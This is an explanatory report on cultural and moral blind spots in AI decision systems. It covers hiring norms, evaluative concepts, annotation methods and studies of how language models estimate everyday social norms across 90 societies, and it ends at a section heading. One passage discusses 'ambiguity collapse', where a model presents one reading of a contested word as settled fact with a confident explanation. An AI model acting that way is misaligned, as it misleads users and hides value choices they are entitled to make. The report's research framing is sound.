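# Cultural and Moral Blind Spots in AI Decision Systems

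## What does it mean for a decision to depend on social norms?

A decision system is software that scores, ranks or classifies people or cases, or recommends what to do about them, whether or not a person signs off. Employers use these systems to score job interviews, care providers take advice from them, and they inform some legal decisions. The right answer in these settings often depends on a social norm, which is a shared expectation about how people should behave in a given situation, usually backed by others' approval or disapproval. Norms vary between and within societies. A cultural or moral blind spot is a systematic error that a system makes because it misses a norm that matters to the decision, and that its usual tests do not reveal.

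A job applicant, asked about a successful project, says that the team did most of the work and that the timing was lucky. One interviewer thinks she is being polite, while another concludes that she achieved little. The interviewers agree on every fact about the project but disagree about how a decent person talks about success.

*Self-Promoting and Modest Job Applicants in Different Cultures* (Schmid Mast, Frauendorfer and Popovic, 2011) tested something close to this. In the study, 44 recruiters from Switzerland and 40 from Canada, all native French speakers, watched a videotaped job interview. Some saw an actor who credited his successes to his own qualities, and the others saw the same actor present the same career facts modestly. The Canadians gave the self-promoter a 54% likelihood of being hired and the modest applicant 21%, while the Swiss gave them 29% and 24%, according to *When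 self-promoting won't help you get a job offer* (Fradera, 2011). The Swiss ratings were therefore only 5 points apart, compared with 33 for the Canadians. Most of that difference came from the self-promoter, whom the Swiss rated much lower than the Canadians did. In the modest version, the actor also paused, fidgeted and said that he was not sure, so some of the Canadian gap may be a reaction to nerves.

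Expectations differ elsewhere. *Cross-Cultural Interview Practices* (Bourdage, Derous and colleagues, 2021), a review for the main American society of industrial psychologists, describes self-presentation in Ghana and South Africa that stresses humility and social harmony, and notes that Indigenous Australians may avoid eye contact or stay silent for a long time as a sign of respect. It also warns against treating a country as a culture. Within East Asia, it reports, applicants of Japanese background seem to favour confidence and those of Chinese background modesty. This is in tension with a Canadian study, summarised in UBC's *Job interviews reward narcissists, punish applicants from modest cultures*, in which applicants of Japanese, Chinese and Korean heritage were all less likely to get a "definitely hire" rating. Broad regional labels are a poor guide to what an individual applicant means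 by a modest answer.

### What people do and what they approve of

*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that "norm" can mean either a rule or expectation that members of a group share or the group's average behaviour. Only the first meaning fits the applicant's case. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but this is not a social norm, because they would do it whatever their neighbours did. That example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), which also sets out an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. On her account, people follow a norm provided they believe that others will follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others think it ought to be followed (a normative expectation). The applicant plays down her part because she expects other applicants to do the same and expects interviewers to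 think badly of boasting, and she might talk quite differently if she lost either belief.

People can be badly wrong about what their neighbours approve of. In one study described in the same entry, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Surveys of what people do, what they privately think and what they believe others think could therefore give three different results in the same town.

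This matters for software because records mostly capture conduct. A file of ten thousand interviews shows how often applicants praise themselves, but not whether interviewers liked it, unless someone wrote that down. Norms also depend on the situation. According to one entry that Cheng and colleagues take from an existing collection, people in Chile may arrive slightly late at a social gathering but should be on time for a business meeting. A combined count of late arrivals would not accurately describe either situation.

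### Words that describe and judge at once

Norms enter official decisions mostly through vocabulary. A care worker must decide whether a parent was neglectful, a manager must decide whether an applicant came across as professional, and a judge must decide whether a defendant is remorseful. Anyone who uses these words is both describing a person and judging them. Philosophers call such concepts "thick", a term from Bernard Williams, but this report uses "evaluative concept". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that calling an act selfish means condemning it and also saying that the person put themselves before others, whereas someone who calls an act bad says almost nothing about what happened.

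Suppose a mother leaves a nine-year-old at home for two hours while an aunt next door listens out. The age, the hours and the aunt are facts. Calling the mother "neglectful" adds a judgment that she fell short of what a parent owes a child, which depends partly on whether people in that community count an aunt next door as supervision. Once the word is in the file, an agency has a reason to act. An annotator (a person who labels examples for a model) makes this judgment when recording neglect, but not when recording that the child was alone for two hours.

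A system may be unable to learn to apply such a word from its factual part alone. The philosopher John McDowell argued that an outsider who did not grasp the evaluative point of a community's concept could not predict which new cases insiders would apply it to, because the cases share no purely factual feature that an outsider could pick out. If he is right, no checklist of hours and ages will match insiders' use of "neglectful". But his argument is about what it takes to understand a concept, and a model trained on a great deal of insiders' talk is not quite the outsider he describes. How well such models apply these words has to be measured.

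Evaluative words are also indeterminate, and *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes two ways they can be. A word may have several distinct meanings, as "harmful" covers physical, emotional and reputational harm, or it may have one meaning with no clear cutoff, as "tall" does. "Qualified" is indeterminate in both ways. It can mean productive, good for the team or able to lead, and even after an employer picks one of these, somebody still has to decide how much is enough.

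### How a decision system arrives at an answer

A conventional decision system begins with examples, such as recorded interviews. Each example has a label, perhaps a recruiter's rating. The developer chooses an objective, a number that measures how far the system's scores are from the labels. Training then adjusts the system to reduce that number. Finally, somebody sets a cut-off, and applicants who score above it go on to the next round.

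Social norms can enter a system through its training labels. If the objective is the average squared difference between score and label, the best possible score for a given kind of interview is the average label that such interviews received. Suppose recruiters like those in the Swiss and Canadian experiment supply the labels, nine in ten of them are Canadian, and the system has no information about who rated whom. It will learn to give the self-promoter 0.9 × 54 + 0.1 × 29 = 51.5 and the modest applicant 0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 24 = 21.3. The gap is about 30 points, close to the Canadian 33 and far from the Swiss 5, because most of the raters are Canadian. No one at the company chose that penalty for modesty, but a cut-off of 40 would reject the modest applicant.

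Developers do not always examine closely what their labels measure. *Technology as uncharted territory* (Mussgnug, 2025) describes this problem in international development, where machine-learning practitioners estimate poverty from satellite and mobile-phone data. They commonly skip the checks that poverty researchers would run on the index the model learns to predict, and so treat the index as poverty itself. A recruiter's rating is likewise a proxy for an applicant's quality.

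A large language model (LLM), by contrast, first learns to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text. In preference tuning, human raters, or models standing in for them, then compare answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some developers also write principles in ordinary language and have the model criticise its own answers against them. Finally, the employer writes a prompt, such as a request to rank applicants for "strong culture fit". If the employer has supplied no labelled interviews, the working meaning of "culture fit" comes from the training text, the raters' preferences, any principles the developer wrote and the prompt, and the employer controls only the prompt.

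The model may then settle on one reading of a word that has several legitimate ones, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call "ambiguity collapse." The manager receives a name and a confident explanation, as though there were a fact about who is most qualified. Human interviewers also settle on one reading, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model differs because it applies the same tendency across a huge number of requests, users tend to take its answer as final, and there is usually no procedure for contesting it. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this causes harm. They also grant that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful.

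### Blind spots, noise, prejudice and disagreement

A low score for the modest applicant could have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

An applicant's low interview score could be random error. A poor microphone or a tired rater may lower her score by ten points one day and raise it by ten the next, and errors like this cancel out over many interviews. A blind spot does not cancel out, because it shifts the scores of all applicants who talk as she does in the same direction. Collecting more ratings from the same raters only increases the system's confidence in those skewed scores.

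It could be prejudice, with the rater marking her down because of her group. Prejudice cannot explain the gap between the two styles in the Swiss and Canadian experiment, because all the recruiters watched the same man. Usually the effects of style and group are harder to separate. *Ethnic Minorities' Impression Management in the Interview* (Derous, 2017) reports preliminary work in Belgium in which applicants of Arab or Moroccan background favoured "entitlements", or claims of credit for good outcomes, while Flemish applicants favoured agreeing with the interviewer, so the minority was the less modest group. In the main experiment, 163 raters from the Flemish majority scored minority applicants, and on average the style made no difference. The minority style got lower ratings than the majority style only from raters who scored high on social dominance orientation, the wish for one's own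 group to stand above others, or who considered themselves experienced interviewers. The link with social dominance looks like prejudice, but fixed habits of judging what a good interview sounds like could explain the link with experience at least as well. In either case, software that learned from these raters would copy the penalty, even with no attitude of its own towards any group.

Or the two interviewers may disagree without either making a mistake. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which He and colleagues had a panel of AI models apply written principles from the AI company Anthropic to a set of scenarios. In 85% of the scenarios, the models disagreed about what would count as benefiting humanity. He and colleagues treated the disagreement as inconsistency and proposed tighter rules to remove it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read it as a sign that the principle leaves open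 a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. They would worry even if all the models had agreed, because agreement would hide that choice.

They have the stronger argument about words like "benefit" or "qualified", but in many disagreements one side has no defensible reading, as when a rater has misheard the applicant. A standard can also be one-sided without being a blind spot. If a sales firm knows that some applicants are modest out of courtesy but still wants people who will talk themselves up to customers, it has made a policy that others can criticise. A firm has a blind spot when its software treats courtesy as low achievement and nobody is aware of it.

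### Accurate for whom?

Developers normally test a system by comparing its outputs with human judgements excluded from its training data. Where norms differ, that comparison is meaningful only if someone specifies whose judgements count. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) define the task of matching human moral judgement as predicting P(j | q, π), the probability of each judgement j given a question q and a population π. This probability is undefined if π is not specified.

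The invented hiring system shows how ordinary testing can miss a blind spot. Its score for the self-promoter is 2.5 points away from the average Canadian rating and 22.5 points away from the average Swiss rating. If the developer tests it on both styles equally, with the same nine-to-one mix of raters as in training, the average error is about 2.5 points. That looks excellent and gives the developer no reason to check the Swiss results separately, where the average error is 12.6 points.

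Employers can sometimes check a hiring decision against a measure of job performance that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. Sales totals and error counts, for example, do not depend much on how modestly a person speaks. But many firms measure performance by managers' ratings, and a manager who interprets modesty as weakness in an interview may well do the same in an annual review. It is even harder to say what independent measure could show whether someone is "neglectful" or "remorseful".

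Agreement with a population also doesn't settle whether the population is right, which is the question that starts the dispute over moral relativism. Kierans and colleagues make the narrower point that a model can match people's verdicts without being able to give a valid argument for any of them, and can argue validly from an ethical theory to a verdict that most people reject.

### Hospitals, courts and workplaces

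Naming a country does not fully specify the population either, because the same people hold one another to different norms in different settings. The best-known account of this is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech. On this theory, privacy means that information flows as the norms of the setting allow, not that it stays secret. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) gives the example of patients, who accept that a doctor may pass their records to a specialist but would be shocked if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. To judge a flow, one has to know the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it moves.

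The purposes of each setting underlie these norms. Nissenbaum (2019) calls these purposes the setting's essence in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. Health care, for example, exists to relieve pain and cure disease, among other things, and people disagree about which of its aims come first. Norms also govern some settings more closely than others. They regulate conduct in detail in a court but leave most of it open at a party.

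Mussgnug extends the idea from information to all the norms of a setting, including professional standards and established procedures. For example, psychiatrists rule out alternative conditions one at a time before settling on a diagnosis, and they are supposed to consider how a patient's culture shapes the response to it. A tool that matches symptoms to labels can skip both steps. For Mussgnug, as for Nissenbaum, such a breach is a reason for scrutiny but does not prove that the tool is wrong, since established norms can themselves be misguided or harmful.

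The applicant's habit of saying "we" shows how much the setting matters. In an interview, she may say it out of courtesy. But if she later testifies in court about who approved a payment, "we" would leave out the name the court needs, and even a lawyer from her own town who shares her manners would press her for it.

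## How well do AI models know the norms of different societies?

Language models know the everyday norms of the United States well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios, each of which placed one of 37 behaviours in one of 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In a sample of 555 Americans, each person rated how appropriate 50 of the scenarios were on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to estimate the average American rating for each scenario.

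GPT-4.5 missed the average rating by 0.68 points on a typical scenario, and none of the 555 participants came as close. The participants could only answer in whole numbers, but GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of them when the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers too. Later in 2025, the researchers repeated the test with three newer models. With rounded estimates, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of the participants, OpenAI's GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

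These percentages overstate how well the models did compared with people, because the models predicted the average rating while the people gave their own views. Suppose half the participants rate a behaviour 3 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 5, so every participant is two points away from it, including those who know that opinion is split. A model that answers 5 scores better than all of them. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are mostly reporting what they take the shared standard to be, so their ratings are estimates too. That is partly right, but people's private views can differ from their beliefs about what others think, as they did for the landlords who misjudged one another's views on unmarried couples.

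A follow-up by much of the same team, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed the mismatch by asking 320 people to estimate the American averages for the same 555 scenarios and comparing their estimates with those of six models. The models still clearly outperformed the average person, so the favourable result for the United States holds without the mismatch. Many of the people gave extreme answers, calling a behaviour simply right or wrong, even though the question was about an average.

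### Errors that models share

The follow-up also found that the models tend to make the same mistakes, whereas each person makes different ones. Strimling and colleagues had already seen this in the earlier data. The Americans rated reading in church 6.4 on average, but GPT-4.5 rated it 2.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. The participants may have been thinking of hymn books and scripture. All four models overrated drinking water at a job interview, giving it between 6.9 and 8.3, compared with the participants' 5.4.

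Consulting several models helps less when they share errors. If n estimates have errors of equal size, and any two of those errors have correlation ρ, averaging the estimates multiplies the typical error by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). For four people whose errors are uncorrelated, ρ is 0 and averaging halves the typical error. The four models in the 2025 study had error correlations between 0.29 and 0.60, with an average of 0.49, so averaging their estimates would multiply the typical error by 0.79, a reduction of only about a fifth. An employer who gets the same answer from three chatbots therefore has weaker evidence than three independent sources would provide. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, the best estimates came from combining models with people, because the two groups make different errors.

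### Ninety societies

A model that knows American norms may not know how norms differ between countries. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) presents the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which can be used to test whether it does. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the researchers surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations, 150 scenarios in all. Respondents rated appropriateness on a six-point scale, which the researchers coded from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

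In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked four models to estimate the average rating for each scenario in each society. They tested GPT-5 first, then publicly registered hypotheses based on its results before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

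A model can misjudge the size of the differences between societies or their pattern, meaning which societies are stricter and which are more relaxed. The analysis measures these separately. To measure size, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages for each scenario. A ratio of 1 means that the model's estimates vary as much as the survey averages do. A ratio below 1 indicates compression, meaning that the model estimates smaller differences between societies than the surveys found. To measure pattern, the researchers correlated the model's estimates with the survey averages across societies.

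A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other. Suppose three societies rate singing on a bus at −1, 0 and +1. A model that estimates −0.5, 0 and +0.5 has a perfect correlation but a ratio of only 0.5. One that estimates +1, 0 and −1 has a perfect ratio but swaps the strictest and most relaxed societies.

Figures from Eriksson and colleagues show that the four models did badly on both measures. The last column gives a third measure, the correlation across the 150 scenarios within each society, averaged over societies.

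| Model | Size of variation (1 = correct) | Pattern across societies (1 = perfect) | Agreement within a society (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

Random noise in the survey explains little of this. After the researchers corrected for it, the size ratios were between 0.47 and 0.54, and the pattern correlations were between 0.26 and 0.40.

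The figures in the last column can be high while those beside them are low because people around the world largely agree about everyday behaviour. In the Global Study, norms varied far more from situation to situation than from society to society. Nearly everywhere, people consider shouting at a funeral worse than talking in a park. A model that ignored the name of the country and always gave the world average would therefore agree quite well with any one society. That level of agreement is useful to a traveller who wants to avoid gross offence, but much less useful to someone whose decision depends on how two societies differ.

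Comparing the models with individuals gives similar results. On average across the 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a society's average ratings than 82% of that society's own respondents did. For the other three models, the figure was 46% to 58%. These results are respectable, although the respondents were again giving their own views. They also vary widely between societies, with GPT-5 beating 94% of respondents in one society and 5% in another.

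### What halved differences do to a decision

Compression causes harm near a cut-off. Suppose a company's assistant warns staff posted abroad against any behaviour it rates below 0. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, ratings of eating at the workplace average +0.5 across 90 societies and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The assistant ranks the societies perfectly but halves each society's distance from the average. In a society where the true rating is −0.3, people mildly disapprove. The assistant shrinks the distance from the average from 0.8 to 0.4, so it estimates +0.1 and gives no warning. It warns only where the true rating is below −0.5. About 14 of the 90 societies would disapprove of eating at work, and the assistant would identify about 2 of them.

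None of the four models came close to a perfect ranking. With a correlation of 0.3, the assistant would still flag about two societies, but on average fewer than one of them would be among the 14. The four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable than respondents did, by between 0.2 and 0.6 points on average, so a tool built on them would issue some unnecessary warnings.

Doubling the estimated differences between societies to correct their size would make the estimates worse. If k is the size ratio, r is the correlation, and any general bias is set aside, the average squared error for a scenario, as a share of the true variance between societies, is 1 + k² − 2kr. A model that gives every society the same correct average has k = 0 and an error of 1. GPT-5's figures give an error of 1 + 0.24 − 0.26 = 0.98, almost no improvement on ignoring the country altogether. The other three models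 have errors between 0.91 and 1.00. Stretching GPT-5's differences to their full size (k = 1) would raise its error to 1.46.

This calculation is rough because it treats averages over 150 scenarios as if they described a single scenario, and because the models do better on the scenarios where societies disagree most. But the formula has its minimum at k = r, so a forecaster who knows little about how societies differ should keep the estimates close together. The models' weak grasp of how societies differ is therefore the more serious of the two faults.

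### Kissing, talking and development

The models' estimates match the pattern much better for some behaviours than for others. Across societies, GPT-5's estimates had an average correlation with the survey of 0.62 for kissing on the mouth, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing. The lowest correlations were for bargaining and using a mobile phone (both 0.12), reading a newspaper (0.11) and talking (0.07). The order was nearly the same for the other three models.

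The models were best at identifying norms about behaviours that people consider vulgar. The Global Study had asked some respondents what a person who disapproved of each behaviour would say was wrong with it. The more often they chose "vulgar", rather than inconsiderate or senseless, the better the models identified which societies disapproved. This held in all four models after Eriksson and colleagues allowed for how much societies differed on each scenario. They call their interpretation provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviours. Those behaviours do not include modesty in an interview or leaving a child with a neighbour. These two cases depend on norms about ordinary talk and domestic arrangements, and the results give no reason to think that models know such norms as well as they know norms about kissing.

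At first sight, the models also seemed more accurate for richer countries. The researchers compared each model's error with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Across 85 societies, the correlation was between −0.52 and −0.77, depending on the model, so errors tended to be smaller for more developed societies.

Most of this link disappears after adjusting for how unusual a society's norms are and how widely its survey ratings spread from the best-regarded scenario to the worst. Within a society, the models' estimates varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the survey averages, so they fit better in societies with strong contrasts between good and bad conduct, which tend to be more developed. After the adjustment, the standardised effect of development was between −0.17 and +0.15, and only GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed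 a statistically detectable advantage for developed countries. Development and spread are so closely correlated (0.71) that no regression on these 85 societies can cleanly separate their effects.

The regional results also don't show a consistent Western advantage. The models' agreement with people within a society was highest in the West and Latin America and lowest in Africa. But all four models reproduced the largest share of a society's departures from the world average in Asia, and the West did no better than Africa on this measure. A model can do well on Sweden or Canada partly because the answer it would give for any society happens to fit them.

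Models seem even worse at estimating how norms have changed. A comparable survey from 2000 to 2003 exists for 26 of the societies, and the researchers asked the models to estimate the ratings from that period as well as today's. GPT-5 got the direction of change right in 52% of the scenarios. Always answering "more permissive" would have scored 56%, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with 65%.

### Changing the language, or leaving out the country

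All these prompts were in English, while the survey respondents had answered in local languages. A model might estimate Vietnamese norms more accurately when prompted in Vietnamese. Eriksson and colleagues tested this with 30 scenarios in 16 societies, using the survey's translations. The average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points, which for most of the models is within the margin of uncertainty, and the correlations with the survey rose by 0.04 to 0.12.

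Using local languages reduced compression more noticeably, removing between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation. The largest gain was in Claude Opus 4.6, whose size ratio rose from 0.41 to 0.82. Its answers differed more between societies, but they didn't reflect the actual differences much better, as its correlation with the survey rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia are an especially good test because respondents in both countries filled in the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries' answers, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. When many societies share a language, the language is a poor guide to the norms of any one of them.

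A team led by Aliah Zewail of the University of Massachusetts Amherst compared models' estimates of moral values with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries and underestimated it elsewhere. The underestimates persisted when the researchers used local languages in nine countries. The study tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of individualist and collectivist values in three models, found that stating the user's country changed the answers more than changing the language did. Switching to the user's language moved Claude towards collectivist values but Gemini towards individual autonomy.

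Many real prompts name no country. When Eriksson and colleagues left the society out, three of the four models gave ratings closest to the ones they had given for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, Australia came first and the United States second. The models' default ratings therefore resemble their own estimates of American norms, but those estimates differ somewhat from the ratings Americans gave. In the survey data, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in closeness to the models' default ratings.

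### Students, volunteers and missing comparisons

A poor match between models and the Global Study could be due to the survey's sample, and the models may have described the general public correctly. The study recruited whoever it could reach through universities, email, social media and survey companies. In the average society, 70% of respondents were students, and the average age was 28.

Eriksson and colleagues reply that in the 54 societies with enough students to check, the students' average ratings were almost identical to those of the full sample, with a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to estimate what university students would say, its estimates correlated at 0.30 with the students' actual ratings, barely higher than the 0.28 it had achieved with the general prompt. The study's measures of broader values also correlate with nationally representative surveys,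 at 0.73 for acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality, 0.74 for views on gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God.

These checks are reassuring but incomplete. Students make up most of each sample, so a high correlation between the students and the whole sample is partly automatic. The other respondents were recruited through similar channels and are unlikely to include many elderly farmers. If students around the world resemble one another more than their grandparents do, societies differ more than the survey found, and the models' compression is worse than measured. But recruitment also varied from site to site, which could have created differences between samples that do not exist between societies and made the models look worse than they are, particularly on the pattern. Only representative surveys of everyday norms could resolve this.

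The evidence also lacks a human comparison, because nobody asked people to estimate the norms of 90 societies, nearly all of them foreign, as the models did. The poor correlations show that these models are unreliable guides to cultural difference, but a recruiter in Toronto might well do worse if asked about manners in Rwanda.

### Why do the differences go missing?

Models do better on norms about vulgar behaviours, perhaps because, as Eriksson and colleagues suggest, people rarely write ordinary norms down. Guidebooks, news reports and religious teaching discuss kissing in public, but hardly anyone records whether people in a given country mind a colleague reading the newspaper at work. This explanation fits the data well, but models may instead be inferring norms from general knowledge about a country. A model could guess that a religious country disapproves of public kissing without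 having read about kissing there, but that kind of knowledge would not help it much in predicting attitudes to reading the newspaper at work.

Writing is also unevenly distributed across languages and countries. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models the personal details of 64,000 people in 64 countries and had them predict each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. After adjustment for factors such as income and health, reported satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, depending on the country. In the models' predictions, most countries were within half a point of the United States. Errors were larger for countries with lower development and less internet access, as one would expect if the models had been trained on less writing from those places.

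But the same countries differ from rich ones in many other ways, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues did not measure how much text about each country the models had been trained on. The models were also fairly small, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the study of everyday norms, the effect of development mostly vanished after adjustment, and models captured the peculiarities of Western societies no better than those of other societies. Uneven amounts of training text are therefore a plausible cause of some errors, but the evidence for this is weaker than the simple correlation with development suggests.

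A model may also know things that a prompt fails to bring out. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, argue that survey-style questions often draw neutral or cautious answers that hide a model's underlying preferences. The strongest evidence that prompts matter comes from Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), who had four open-weight models simulate 300 survey respondents per country in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*. When the prompt said only that the respondent was born in and lived in a certain country, the models exaggerated the differences between countries to between 184% and 501% of the real figure. When the prompt gave the same models a detailed persona, the differences shrank to between 14% and 59% of the real figure.

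The percentages exaggerate the differences because the study's measure of divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap between countries, so 184% to 501% means gaps of about 1.4 to 2.2 times their true size. The measure also ignores direction, so a model that swapped two countries' positions could still get a perfect score. In addition, the detailed personas were not tailored to the country, and giving respondents everywhere the same mix of traits would flatten differences in any model. The result shows that compression is not a fixed property of language models, but not that the right prompt makes them accurate.

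Changes in wording have so far made little difference for the larger models. Eriksson and colleagues tried asking directly how appropriate a behaviour was in a society, instead of asking what respondents would say, and separately tried a scale from 0 to 100. The size ratio stayed between 0.41 and 0.55 throughout. A general tendency to avoid large numbers does not explain this, because the models exaggerate the contrasts between scenarios within a society. These checks do not show whether a very different prompt, such as one with worked examples, would do better.

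Later training could also contribute. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found that the first stage of instruction training in one family of models halved the spread of simulated answers within countries. This spread differs from the gap between countries, but the two may have related causes. Preference tuning may also contribute, since it tends to average over raters.

Eriksson and colleagues say that their analyses cannot distinguish a model that lacks knowledge of a society from one that has the knowledge but does not use it or cannot convert it into a number on a scale. The difference affects how to fix the problem, because a better prompt can only draw out knowledge that is already in the model. If the knowledge is missing, someone will have to collect it.

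## What is lost when human judgements become training data?

Developers usually collect knowledge about norms by paying annotators to label examples. An annotator shown a photograph of an office outfit may find the outfit acceptable overall, have a doubt about one detail and know colleagues who would object, but the training file records only "yes" or "no". The information lost depends on the question the developer asked and on how the developer combines the answers of several annotators. In language models, preference tuning can then remove much of the remaining disagreement.

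### Asking about facts, asking about violations

Suppose a school bans short skirts and a developer wants software that spots violations. The developer could ask annotators whether each skirt is short, then have the software apply the ban. The annotators' answers to this factual question are descriptive labels. Or the developer could show annotators the ban and ask whether each outfit breaks it, which produces normative labels. Since the ban concerns only length, the two methods ought to agree.

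In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people who label the features a rule prohibits and people who judge whether the rule was broken do not reach the same results. The researchers invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each code listed three features, any of which counted as a violation. The pet code, for instance, excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 annotators labelled each item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, annotators said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any yes as a violation. In the normative condition, annotators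 read the code, said whether the item broke it and then picked out the features that justified their answer.

The factual answers produced more violations under all four codes. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. It was much larger for some items than for others. The two groups of annotators gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals that people found hard to classify. They differed significantly on only 3.5% of all comments.

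Part of the gap could arise because the rule counts an item as a violation if an annotator reports any one feature. An annotator who wrongly reports each of three features 5% of the time will report at least one on about 14% of items that have none (1 − 0.95³), whereas a direct question about the violation gives the annotator only one chance to make a mistake. This cannot explain the whole gap, because annotators also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when they were judging violations.

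Balagopalan and colleagues then trained standard image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against held-out normative labels. The classifiers trained on factual answers were less accurate under every code and wrongly flagged more items as violations. On average, training on factual answers reduced accuracy as much as randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For the forum comments, using a larger text model improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the smaller model on normative labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%, though results for comments varied considerably between training runs. These were small classifiers trained on a few thousand items, so the percentages do not carry over to today's language models.

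### The benefit of the doubt

People who can see that a skirt is short may still hesitate to call it a violation. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone. Wrongly reporting a violation could get the wearer into trouble, whereas a mistake about the skirt's length is only a wrong description.

Suppose an annotator weighs the harm of wrongly reporting a violation, F, against the harm of missing one, M. To minimise expected harm, they should report a violation only when its probability is above F/(F + M). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false report is twice as bad as a miss, it rises to 67%. At that threshold, someone who is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short will answer "short" to the factual question and "no violation" to the normative one. Collecting more factual answers would not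 reveal the threshold, because those answers don't record how bad each mistake is.

Balagopalan and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not measure how much harm the annotators thought a mistake would do. It fits their results imperfectly, because the gap for meals was as large as the gap for pets and larger than the gap for clothing, although a school that wrongly drops a dish from its menu does little harm.

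The researchers' case against other explanations is stronger. The normative annotators might have known more about the setting, since an outfit that shows a lot of skin for an office may be ordinary at a party. To check this, the researchers had a third group answer the factual questions after learning the setting. This group's answers still produced significantly different verdicts from the normative labels, and for meals and pets, knowing the setting made no detectable difference. It also made no difference whether the researchers asked about "compliance" or "violation", or whether annotators gave their verdict before or after assessing the features. Vagueness alone would not produce a gap in one consistent direction, since "large" is equally vague in both conditions. Prejudice against protected groups is unlikely to explain a gap in verdicts on fried food.

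All the annotators lived in the United States or Canada and worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where clients had approved over 98% of their earlier work. The researchers also chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller in a random set of photographs. Balagopalan and colleagues expect direct judgements to vary between cultures, but they cannot tell how from this sample. If the benefit-of-the-doubt account is right, the gap could reverse where people think it worse to miss a violation than to report one wrongly, as they may when a child shows signs of abuse. The threshold would then fall below 50%, and normative labels would be the harsher ones.

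Few developers disclose what they asked their annotators, so it is hard to know how often they use factual labels for normative decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues "strongly suspect" that this is standard practice, but could name only a few examples, including software that checks clothing on construction sites and software that watches students during online exams. Developers make a similar substitution in criminal justice when they use rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending.

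Some researchers now ask directly about the harm a decision might do. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), a study of the filters that developers use to remove harmful text, two linguistics students said whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, and what harm might follow from keeping it and from removing it. They agreed on 85% of the removals, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Their answers at least record a judgement about what to do and some of the reasons for it.

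### Are language models harsh judges too?

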